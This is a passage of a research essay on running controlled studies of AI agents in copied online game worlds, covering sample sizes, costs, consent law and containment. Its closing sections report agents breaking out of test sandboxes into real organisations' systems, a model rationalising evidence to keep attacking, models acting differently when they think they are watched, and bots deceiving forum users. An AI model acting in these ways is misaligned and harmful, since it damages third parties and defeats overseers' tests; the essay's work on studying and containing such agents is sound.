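The same worlds could also test possible remedies for collusion, such as changing the smallest amount by which a seller can alter a price. Hammond and colleagues cite the same 2022 study once for the idea that larger steps obstruct collusion and once for the idea that smaller steps reduce the incentive for it. Both may be true in different markets, but a regulator would need to know which applies. Some worlds could set the minimum change at 1 ISK and others at 10,000 ISK.

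#### Identity checks and activity caps

A single player can pretend to be many people. If every newcomer to a world gets a grant of 1 million ISK, somebody with 20 accounts gets 20 million. Tomašev and colleagues propose proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one unique human. Researchers could require it in half the worlds and measure how much of the grant money goes to players' second and later accounts. The check would have failed if players got round it by renting credentials from their friends, or if it put off so many honest newcomers that it did more harm than the fraud.

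A cap on activity would test whether the agents' speed makes the market unstable. Hammond and colleagues mention enforced pauses and limits on how many agents may interact. A simple cap would allow each account 200 market orders a day, roughly what a keen human trader might place. If price falls in capped worlds with agents were no larger than in worlds without agents, speed was probably the cause of the instability. If the falls stayed large, the more likely cause was that the agents all behave alike, and a cap would do little good.

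#### Recovery after agents leave

A copied world could test the claim that wide deployment of agents is hard to undo. On day 60, researchers would remove the agents from a randomly chosen half of the worlds that have them. They would then count the days until prices and the number of human miners returned to the range found in worlds that never had agents. A return within a month would suggest that deployment can be undone fairly easily. If the worlds were still different when the study ended, some of the agents' effects would have lasted after their removal.

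Agents will probably cause changes that last after they are removed. If miners give up because agents undersell them, their corporations may break up, leaving nobody to teach beginners once the agents are gone. Hammond and colleagues' account of phase transitions also supports this expectation, because an abrupt change can destroy the stable state to which a system used to return. After the RuneScape bans of 2011, there was no copy of the game without a history of bots to show what a full recovery would look like.

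### Music Lab and the problem with one copy

Two copies of a world can develop differently even if researchers treat them exactly alike. The best evidence comes from Music Lab, an online music market. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes two experiments there, in which 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The site assigned a fifth of the visitors to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned a tenth to each of eight worlds, where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, and the visitors didn't know that there were other worlds.

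The first experiment ran for 69 days with 7,149 people and displayed the songs in random positions. The second ran for 83 days with 7,192 people and listed the most downloaded songs first. Each world had about 700 visitors, far more than each group had in the experiments with people and bots.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues judged a song's quality by its popularity in the group that could not see the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the example of "Life's Mystery", which finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds and in the top half in the other two. Researchers who had run only one world might have called the song a failure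 or a success, depending on the world.

Inequality between songs also varied. The Gini coefficient of downloads ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the first experiment's eight worlds and from 0.45 to 0.56 across the second's, where it was about 0.16 higher on average. With only one world from each experiment, researchers could have found a difference as small as 0.03 or as large as 0.28.

Suppose the researchers had added agents to one of the first experiment's worlds, and the agents had no effect. They could still have found a gap of 0.14 between that world and another from the same experiment, almost as large as the average difference between the two experiments. If they had only one world with agents and one without, they could not have told this chance gap from a real effect. The red-meat experiment by Gaubert and colleagues has this weakness.

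With eight worlds in each experiment, luck is a poor explanation for the difference in inequality. If the two experiments did not really differ, the chance that the second would have all eight of the highest values would be one in 12,870. But the experiments differed in more than how the songs were listed. They ran one after the other and attracted different people, with about 36% female participants in the first and 74% in the second. Salganik and Watts later ran a third experiment with the most popular songs listed first and 2,930 older, more international participants, 38% of them female. Inequality was similar to that in the second experiment, which makes the change of audience a less likely explanation.

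Several copies also let researchers measure how unpredictable outcomes are. Salganik and colleagues took the difference in a song's share of downloads between each pair of worlds and averaged it over all pairs and songs. This average was higher where visitors could see download counts than where they could not. Agents might also make outcomes less predictable. For example, the price of ore might crash in some worlds and soar in others while its average across worlds stayed the same, and a study that compared only averages would miss this.

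### How many worlds a study needs

Researchers should assign people to worlds at random and then draw lots again to decide which worlds get agents. They also have to analyse the results by world. Five hundred players in one market do not provide 500 separate pieces of evidence about it, because a single crash can ruin them all. The design effect is the factor by which a sample loses information in this way:

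D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of players in each world, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation between players that comes from differences between worlds. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference which world a player is in, D is 1, and no information is lost. If ρ is 1, everybody in a world has the same result, so researchers learn no more from 500 players in that world than from one.

Even a small ρ has a large effect. With 500 players per world and a ρ of 0.05, D is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95. Ten such worlds have 5,000 players but provide only as much information as about 193 independent people (5,000 / 25.95). The table uses a ρ of 0.05 throughout.

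| Worlds | Players in each | Total players | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 168 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 193 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 385 |

Researchers would get twice as much information by doubling the number of worlds, but almost no more by raising the number of players in each world from 500 to 1,000. For most of the six questions, a game with 20,000 people in one world would therefore be a worse experiment than a much smaller game that researchers can copy 20 times.

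To work out how many worlds are enough, researchers can treat each world's result as a single observation. Let k be the number of worlds in each arm, meaning each condition of the experiment. Let σ be the standard deviation of results between worlds in the same arm, and δ the difference between the two arms that the study should be able to detect. The standard error of the difference between the arms is σ√(2/k). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That gives

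k ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)².

If agents change the result by one standard deviation, the study needs about 16 worlds with agents and 16 without. If they change the result by half as much, the study needs about 63 of each.

In Music Lab, the Gini coefficient had a range of 0.14 across eight worlds, which suggests a standard deviation (σ) of about 0.05. A study with that much variation would need about 16 worlds per arm to detect a change of 0.05. Salganik, in *musiclab*, lists the data as publicly available, so anyone planning a study can calculate the variation exactly. The variation might be much greater in a game with wars and theft than in a market for free songs, so researchers should run a few trial worlds first.

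The formula gives too few worlds when the number needed is very small, because researchers would have to estimate σ from those few worlds. The usual correction replaces the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in that estimate. It raises 16 worlds per arm only to 17. But if the expected difference is two standard deviations, it raises the number from four to six, and a study with four worlds per arm would detect that difference only about 65% of the time.

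A study with smaller worlds would need far fewer players. If ρ is 0.05 regardless of world size, 18 worlds of 100 players in each arm can detect the same difference as 16 worlds of 500, with 3,600 players in total instead of 16,000. But 100 people may be too few to support rival alliances or a market with many sellers. If so, the results would be precise but might not apply to communities that have them.

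Two other methods would reduce the number of worlds needed. The researchers could run every world without agents for a month, measure its price swings, and adjust for them in the analysis. If swings in the first month have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, the study needs only about half as many worlds. The researchers could also test two rules at once, such as an identity check and an activity cap. Eight worlds would have neither rule, eight would have only the identity check, eight would have only the cap, and eight would have both, so the study could compare 16 worlds with each rule to 16 without it. This works well only if the effect of one rule doesn't depend much on the other.

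A study of this size would produce hundreds of measures, and some would differ between the arms by chance. The researchers should therefore publish their main measure for each question before they start, as the discussion-bot team did when it preregistered its trials.

### Players who talk across copies

Players like to discuss their games, so people in different copies would probably find each other. If a player in a world with agents works out how the agents set prices, a friend in a world without them might adopt the same method. The two worlds would then become more alike, and the study would understate the agents' effect.

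Music Lab had this problem on a small scale. According to the supplement to Salganik and colleagues' paper, the team let everybody take part but excluded data that might be contaminated, since turning people away would have encouraged them to lie. They excluded data from visitors who had heard about a particular song or band from a friend, but kept data from those who had only heard about the experiment. They also excluded anything a visitor did after logging off or more than two hours after registering, because the visitor might have talked to friends by then. The team used browser cookies to send returning visitors back to the same world. When two bands linked to the experiment from their own sites, the team had the links removed.

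Salganik and colleagues argue that any remaining leakage between the eight worlds probably made them more similar, so the true unpredictability was at least as great as they measured. In a copied game, leakage might also exaggerate a difference between copies. Players who hear that another copy has helpful AI partners might feel cheated and stop trying, which would make it appear that the agents had made their own world more productive.

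A two-hour limit would not work in a study that lasts for months. Researchers could instead measure how much information leaks between worlds by hiding a valuable cache in a different place in each one. If several players in world 7 go straight to the spot where world 3's cache is hidden, that would suggest that players in the two worlds have been in contact. Recruiting groups of friends and keeping each group in one world would also reduce leakage, because they would have less reason to talk to people in other worlds.

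Agents can also leak information between worlds. If one agent plays characters in ten worlds with a single memory, it can use what it learned from a theft in one world to prevent a theft in another. Agents in different copies therefore need separate memories, and the underlying models must not be trained on the logs until the study is over.

### Players who leave early

Even short experiments lose participants. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) describes a group task of about 35 minutes. Of the 824 people who enrolled and were randomly assigned, 748 were in the final sample, a loss of about 9%. Researchers should expect to lose many more in a study that runs for months.

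Losing participants harms a study most when the condition being tested drives them away. Suppose a world with agents starts with 500 people, 200 of whom are willing to trade with an agent. If 150 of the unwilling people leave because they dislike the agents, 200 of the remaining 350 are willing. Trust then appears to have risen from 40% to 57%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Researchers should count leaving the world as an outcome and ask people why they left. They should also analyze everyone, including those who left, under the condition they were randomly assigned. For some measures, such as wealth on the last day, they would have to decide in advance what value to give people who left. If another reasonable value would change the conclusion, the study has not settled the question.

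### Copies without the old friendships

A studio can copy every ship, debt and title in a game's database, but it can't copy the players. If 500 players of a large game join a copy, most of its alliances will consist of characters whose players are still on the live server. A director might log in to find the corporation's treasury intact but the other members absent. The copies would start with identical objects but different players, since each player can take part in only one copy.

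One solution is to start each copy as a new society of strangers with equal possessions, as Music Lab started every song with no downloads. That makes the copies easy to compare, but it tests only how agents affect a community that is just forming. Agents might have much less influence in a group whose members have trusted each other for ten years.

The other solution is to recruit whole corporations and randomly assign each one to a world. Members would keep their friendships and grudges with each other but lose those with outsiders. The worlds would also be less alike at the start, because one might receive three peaceful mining corporations and another a gang of pirates. This would increase σ, so the study would need more worlds. Recruiting strangers would be enough for a test of price steps, but a study of recovery needs relationships that agents could damage.

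### Runs that end too soon

Small advantages take time to show. If an agent and a person start with equal wealth and the agent's grows by 1% a day more, the agent will be about 15% richer after two weeks and six times as rich after 180 days. The difference could look harmless in a two-week trial, even if agents would be buying up whole regions within six months.

To check whether they had stopped too early, the Music Lab teams plotted inequality and unpredictability as more visitors arrived. Both measures had levelled off, so the teams did not expect more visitors to change the results much. Researchers with a copied world could make the same plots, but levelling off would be weaker evidence that the study had run long enough, because players can make long-term plans together. Prices in a game could hold steady for three months and then collapse when an alliance launched an attack it had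 spent those months preparing.

A study should run long enough to capture the slowest process it is meant to measure. A month may be enough to see how agents set prices, but a test of whether people forgive an agent needs time for the betrayal, the revenge and what follows. To limit the effect of cheating just before the end, researchers could keep the closing date secret, or leave the final weeks out of the main analysis and report them separately.

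## Cost, speed, consent and containment: the practical limits

A study of a lasting community has to run its agents for months, and somebody has to pay for every decision the agents make. The game's studio has to allow the study, the players have to consent to it, and the agents have to stay inside the game.

### What the agents would cost

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. They charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. Suppose an agent plays for four hours a day and makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 480 a day. For each decision it reads 5,000 tokens of instructions, memories and game data, and writes 200. If a million tokens cost $2 to read and $10 to write, each decision costs 1.2 cents and a day's play costs $5.76. A thousand agents would cost about $518,000 over 90 days.

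The prices and habits in this estimate are assumptions, and the total depends heavily on them. Each row of the table below changes one assumption and leaves the others the same.

| Assumption | Cost per agent per day | 1,000 agents for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | $5.76 | $518,400 |
| 4,000 of the tokens read are repeats, at a tenth of the price | $2.30 | $207,360 |
| A smaller model, at a tenth of both prices | $0.58 | $51,840 |
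| The agent writes 2,000 tokens per decision | $14.40 | $1,296,000 |
| The agent plays 24 hours a day | $34.56 | $3,110,400 |

The discount in the second row is for caching, in which the provider stores text the model has recently read, such as the game's rules, and charges less when the model reads it again. The fourth row allows for models that write out their reasoning before they act.

According to The Decoder, Aivilization's team claimed in a press release that running an agent cost $2 a month, about 95% less than in similar systems. The basic estimate is $173 a month. The team had not announced the technical details, so outsiders could not check its figure, but it is plausible. With both the smaller model and the caching discount, an agent would cost about $7 a month, or $2 if it made a decision every 105 seconds instead of every 30.

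A cheap agent may not be the right one to study, though. In Anthropic's trading test, the newer model earned ten times the return of the older one. If companies are going to deploy the better trader, researchers will learn little about the effects of that deployment by studying a market full of the worse one.

People could cost much more than agents. In a study with 32 worlds of 500 members each, where agents make up 10% of the members in 16 worlds and none in the rest, the 800 agents would cost about $415,000 over 90 days. Paying the 15,200 people $10 an hour for four hours a day would cost about $55 million over the same period. If people played for pleasure and received $50 each for filling in surveys, they would cost $760,000. The study therefore depends more on people enjoying the game than on the price of tokens. Servers and staff would cost extra, but a large company or a public research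 funder could afford the agents.

### Response time and memory

Speed is harder to improve by spending more, because the more capable models tend to be slower. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games as people do, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. An agent in a moving world has to respond quickly, so the team built SIMA 2 on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model that is generally less capable than Gemini Pro. Some of the test tasks had time limits of three seconds.

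The need for speed also limits what the agent remembers. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes the agent's memory of its interactions as "relatively short" because it can take in only a limited amount of text and video and still respond quickly. The agent also has trouble with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning.

The SIMA Team partly got round this by pairing SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro, which periodically looked at the recent video, gave SIMA 2 its next instructions, and wrote a summary for itself to read the next time. A summary can preserve a plan for longer than SIMA 2's memory lasts, but the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out. If Igor steals an agent's ore in March and Gemini Pro rewrites the summary every few minutes, the theft may have dropped out by April, while a human victim could still hold it against him three years later.

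An agent could instead keep all its notes. At 400 tokens a day, it would have 438,000 tokens after three years. Reading them all before each decision would raise the cost of a decision from 1.2 cents to about 89 cents and slow the agent down. Searching the notes for relevant entries would be cheaper. But if Igor comes back under another name, a search for that name won't find the notes about him, whereas a person might recognise the way he haggles.

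Later systems have improved on SIMA 2's endurance. Anthropic (2026) describes security tests in which Claude actively worked for about 10 to 34 hours in a single run, and its agents traded through six months of market time in a replay of EVE Online. Neither case shows that an agent can keep up a relationship with a person for months. Reaction time also remains a problem, since the Claude agents in EVE Frontier had to write programs to fight for them.

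Researchers can largely avoid the speed problem by studying trade and diplomacy, where a player can wait 30 seconds for an answer. Memory is a bigger problem, because if players kept cheating a forgetful agent, that would be evidence about its memory rather than about people's attitudes to AI. Before the study starts, researchers could cheat each agent in a trial run and check a month later whether it can still identify who did it.

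General-purpose models also need training on gameplay before they can play well through a screen and keyboard. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the SIMA Team's tasks and Gemini Pro in 7.0%. Training solved much of this problem, but SIMA 2 then scored about 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test, 20% lower on a science test and 8% lower on a programming test. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest. In a study of mixed communities, however, they mean that the agent in the game differs somewhat from the model that companies use in their offices. Researchers could avoid this by giving agents the game's data as text and a list of permitted commands, as the Diplomacy software does.

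### Agents that never log off

Agents can keep trading while their human rivals sleep, so their share of those online can exceed their share of the population. In a world of 450 people and 50 agents, agents are 10% of the population. If each person plays for four hours a day, an average of 75 people are online at any moment. If the agents never log off, they make up 40% of those online. If people play for only two hours a day, that share rises to 57%.

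Running agents all day would confuse a comparison with people, who play for only part of it. An agent may get rich because it trades well, or because it was the only one online when somebody sold a cargo cheaply at four in the morning. Limiting agents to four hours a day removes this difference and cuts the cost to a sixth. But agents outside games also run all day, and their constant presence may be one of the main ways they change a market. Researchers would do better to limit the agents' hours in some worlds and let them run all day in others. Overcoming this limit therefore takes only a better experimental design and a larger budget.

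### Permission from the game's owner

A game's owner controls its code, servers and records. A player's contract usually forbids automated play, so a researcher who sends agents into a live game without permission risks losing the accounts and the data. A team with permission can do far more, but the owner can still decide which logs the team gets and whether it may publish its findings.

Fenris Creations has given away part of that control. PocketGamer.biz reports that in July 2026 it released the engine and graphics software behind EVE Online as open source, which lets anyone use and alter them. Outsiders could build their own space game on that software, but they would not get EVE's players or its private records. They would have to attract a population from nothing, as the builders of Cosmopolis did.

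The owner may also have a financial interest in the result. When Fenris's managers bought the studio back, they paid $20 million of the price in EVE Frontier tokens, a form of digital money. If a study found that agents had wrecked Frontier's economy, the tokens might lose value. Fenris wouldn't necessarily suppress the finding, but researchers should sign a contract beforehand that guarantees them the full logs and the right to publish, after a short delay for the studio to remove security details and personal data. Without such a contract, the studio could withdraw even paid access when the results look bad.

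The company that supplies the model also controls which version the agents run on. Anthropic tested several models in a simulation of one of its security incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. If a supplier switched models halfway through a study, researchers might wrongly credit the players with improving the agents' behavior. The supplier would have to promise to keep the same version running until the end. Alternatively, researchers could download a model and run it themselves, although it might be weaker than the best commercial ones.

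### Consent and the Reddit experiment

r/changemyview is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In 2025, its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly experimented on members to find out whether AI could change people's minds. The researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some bots posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

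A second AI model searched people's old posts for clues to their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the bots could tailor their arguments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers argued that disclosing the experiment would have made it unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify it (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Their first argument has some merit, and DeepMind hid AlphaStar's matches for a similar reason. But Blizzard had asked players to opt in, so researchers can conceal which opponent is an AI without concealing the whole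 experiment.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Afterwards the university formally warned the lead researcher, and Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers, who had kept the experiment secret to protect the results, decided not to publish them. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants to consult online communities before experiments.

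The damage also extended to people who had never met a bot. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A study in a persistent world could damage trust in the same way. Players might suspect every new recruit of being an agent for years after the agents had gone, so the study would have changed the community it was meant to observe.

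The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first. They also contrasted the Zurich experiment with OpenAI's use of a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were. Using a downloaded copy harms nobody in the forum, but as in a replay simulator, the recorded people cannot react to what the AI does.

Consent is much easier to obtain in a copied world than on a live server. Everyone who enters can agree beforehand to meet unlabelled agents, and can learn afterwards which characters were agents. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's article, which draws on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggests a similar principle for communities: people can approve a type of secret without learning the secret itself. On a live single-shard server, a player who refuses has no other server to move to, and the agents may still affect her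 without ever speaking to her, for example by raising the price of her fuel.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Consent may not be enough in the European Union. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people are informed that it is an AI by their first interaction with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets this duty, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

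Under the guidelines, an AI agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It must also disclose its nature if somebody asks. An exception covers interactions that are obviously with an AI, such as talking to a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. An MMO probably would not qualify, because any character in it might be a person. The duty does not apply to worlds without people, so Google DeepMind's offline instance of EVE Online should not need labels.

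The most useful part of the AI Act for a blinded study, in which players don't know which characters are agents, is its research exclusion. The Act does not cover systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Under the guidelines, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation don't have to reveal which is which, and a copied world would need something similar.

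It is less clear whether the exclusion would cover an agent that runs on a commercial model. Researchers might write the agent's software only for the study, but the company behind the model sells it for many other purposes, and the guidelines' example does not settle such a case. The exclusion also does not cover systems that serve another purpose besides research, so if agents in EVE Frontier were there partly to entertain players or promote the game, the studio and its partners would probably have to label them.

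If the exclusion did not apply, a general warning that agents may be present would not be enough either. Under the guidelines, a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions is not sufficient, nor is a vague statement that a service uses AI. A study could then still compare labelled agents of different kinds, but it could not include unlabelled ones for players in the EU. Researchers could recruit elsewhere, but the results may not hold for Europeans. The law created this limit and could remove it, most simply if the Commission or a national authority confirmed in advance that a particular study qualifies as research.

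### Children and chat logs

Many online games have players under 18, who can't always give valid consent on their own. Under the guidelines, an AI system that may interact with children must come with a notice that a child can understand, and will probably need periodic reminders too. A copied world can admit only adults and check their ages. This is safer, but it may leave important questions unanswered, such as whether teenagers trust agents more readily than their parents do.

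Chat logs are a problem for adults too. Players who have known each other for years talk about illnesses, divorces and lost jobs, and an agent in the conversation may send all of it to the company that runs its model. The Zurich researchers showed how much a model can try to infer from people's old posts, even when they haven't stated the facts themselves. EU data-protection law still applies to research that is excluded from the AI Act.

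Privacy also conflicts with the need to give agents better memories. An agent that remembers for three years who cheated it has, in effect, a file on each of its neighbours. If a player asks the researchers to delete his data, they may also have to delete the agent's memories of him, and a cheat could use such a request to erase his record. Researchers could reduce the conflict by storing players under codes instead of names and keeping only what an agent needs for its dealings in the game. They could also prevent agents from seeing private conversations they aren't part of.

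### Keeping agents inside the game

A sealed copy is safe only if the AI agents inside it can't reach outside systems, and in 2026 several AI tests failed to prevent this. OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, some of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security tests. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, and later a fourth.

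In all four, Claude's task was to find a piece of information hidden on another computer. Its instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as bad, so such incidents are rare. In another case, at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so it was not a leak of this kind.

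A similar misunderstanding could happen with copied worlds, which would need at least a studio, an AI company and a group of researchers to work together. Each might assume that another had closed the connection. They should have somebody try to get out of the copy before any agent enters it, and again after every update. It would also be wise not to tell agents that nothing around them is real, because that gives them less reason to be careful if the barrier fails. Good engineering can deal with this part of the problem.

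Agents can also leave a virtual world by routes their makers have given them, such as e-mail. iLands, which opened to the public on 27 July 2026, lets people create AI characters with their own goals, memories, property and e-mail addresses. The characters earn tokens by selling services and go dormant when they run out of tokens. By 25 September the platform showed a count of more than 81,000 active agents, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026).

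Many of the agents wrote to strangers. Jeff Sebo, who studies the ethics of AI at New York University, received more than 50 messages in a week. One agent asked the Australian researcher Adrian Barnett for data on possibly fraudulent papers. It disclosed that it was an AI and promised not to share the data, but he refused because he didn't know where the data would end up. Another offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and described the payment as vital to its survival.

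Faulty code apparently caused one wave of begging in August by leading agents to conclude, wrongly, that they were about to run out of tokens, according to KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026). The agents needed money and could send e-mail, so they asked people for work without having to break through any barrier. One of the platform's founders said the company had not expected agents to seek research collaborations.

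Other agents have behaved similarly with different goals. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security expert Schneier reproduces an e-mail from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 in a digital wallet into $10. Willison, a software developer and blogger, traced an unwanted thank-you note to AI Village, a non-profit's experiment whose agents started with the goal of raising money for charity.

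A game with tradable money and free conversation offers both things the iLands agents used. In EVE Frontier, where players trade the game's currency for real money, an agent could pay a player to post an advertisement or open an account on another site, and no firewall would detect anything unusual. Banning the exchange of game currency for real money would help only partly, as EVE Online's black market shows.

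A temporary copy has an advantage here, because few people would pay much for currency that will vanish in 90 days. The advantage disappears if researchers pay participants according to their wealth in the game. They should therefore pay a flat fee, or reward success only with items that have no resale value.

Conversation is harder to contain. A player with a phone can carry any message out of the game, and may do it as a favour. EVE's players also build outside tools that connect to the game's data, and each connection is another possible route out. Researchers can cut those connections, block links in chat, watch for requests to do something outside the game and ask players to report them. These measures reduce the risk, but eliminating it would require keeping people out, and free conversation between people and agents is part of the study's purpose.

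### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that suspects it is in a test may behave differently from one doing ordinary work. The security incidents provide some measurements, but they also show how hard it is to establish what a model believes about its situation. Anthropic first reported that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because its instructions described a simulation. After examining the incidents more closely, the company withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed.

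The findings about Claude Mythos 5 were the most troubling. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when researchers showed separate copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, the copies took 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had interpreted only 1% of the same evidence that way in its written reasoning. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing its task.

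Anthropic then changed the record of the incident to make it clearer that the systems were real and let the model continue. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Permission mattered more for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

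Researchers can't rely on asking agents afterwards whether they thought they were in a test. Claude Mythos 5's answers about possible harm varied with whether it had been told that an outside observer would see them. Repeating the test doesn't settle the matter either. The two newer models that acted harmfully in roughly 30% of simulated runs did so only after stating that the setting was simulated. Because they were right, those runs don't show what they would do to a real target.

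These measurements come from hacking exercises, so they don't show whether an agent trades more honestly when it thinks somebody is watching. But a copied world would have the same problem in a more awkward form, because an agent that thought it was in a game would be right. EVE Online allows theft, and a model has probably read plenty about it. One agent might steal only because the rules allow it, while another might recognise the study and behave unusually well, so the game could make agents look either worse or better than they are.

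Researchers could test how much the setting matters by varying what they tell the agents. In some worlds, they would tell the agents only that they are playing EVE. In others, they would add that the other characters belong to people who have spent months building their ships. Both statements are true. If theft fell sharply in the worlds with the added information, the agents' honesty would depend on how they saw the situation, and a company could not rely on good results from the game.

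The best check on a virtual-world study would be to compare agents' conduct in the game with records of the same agents at work. Companies could collect those records from small early deployments, before the agents become common. This comparison would reduce the uncertainty about how agents behave outside the game, but neither a bigger budget nor a new law would remove it, because a study can't be completely safe and also give an agent every reason to think that its actions have ordinary consequences.
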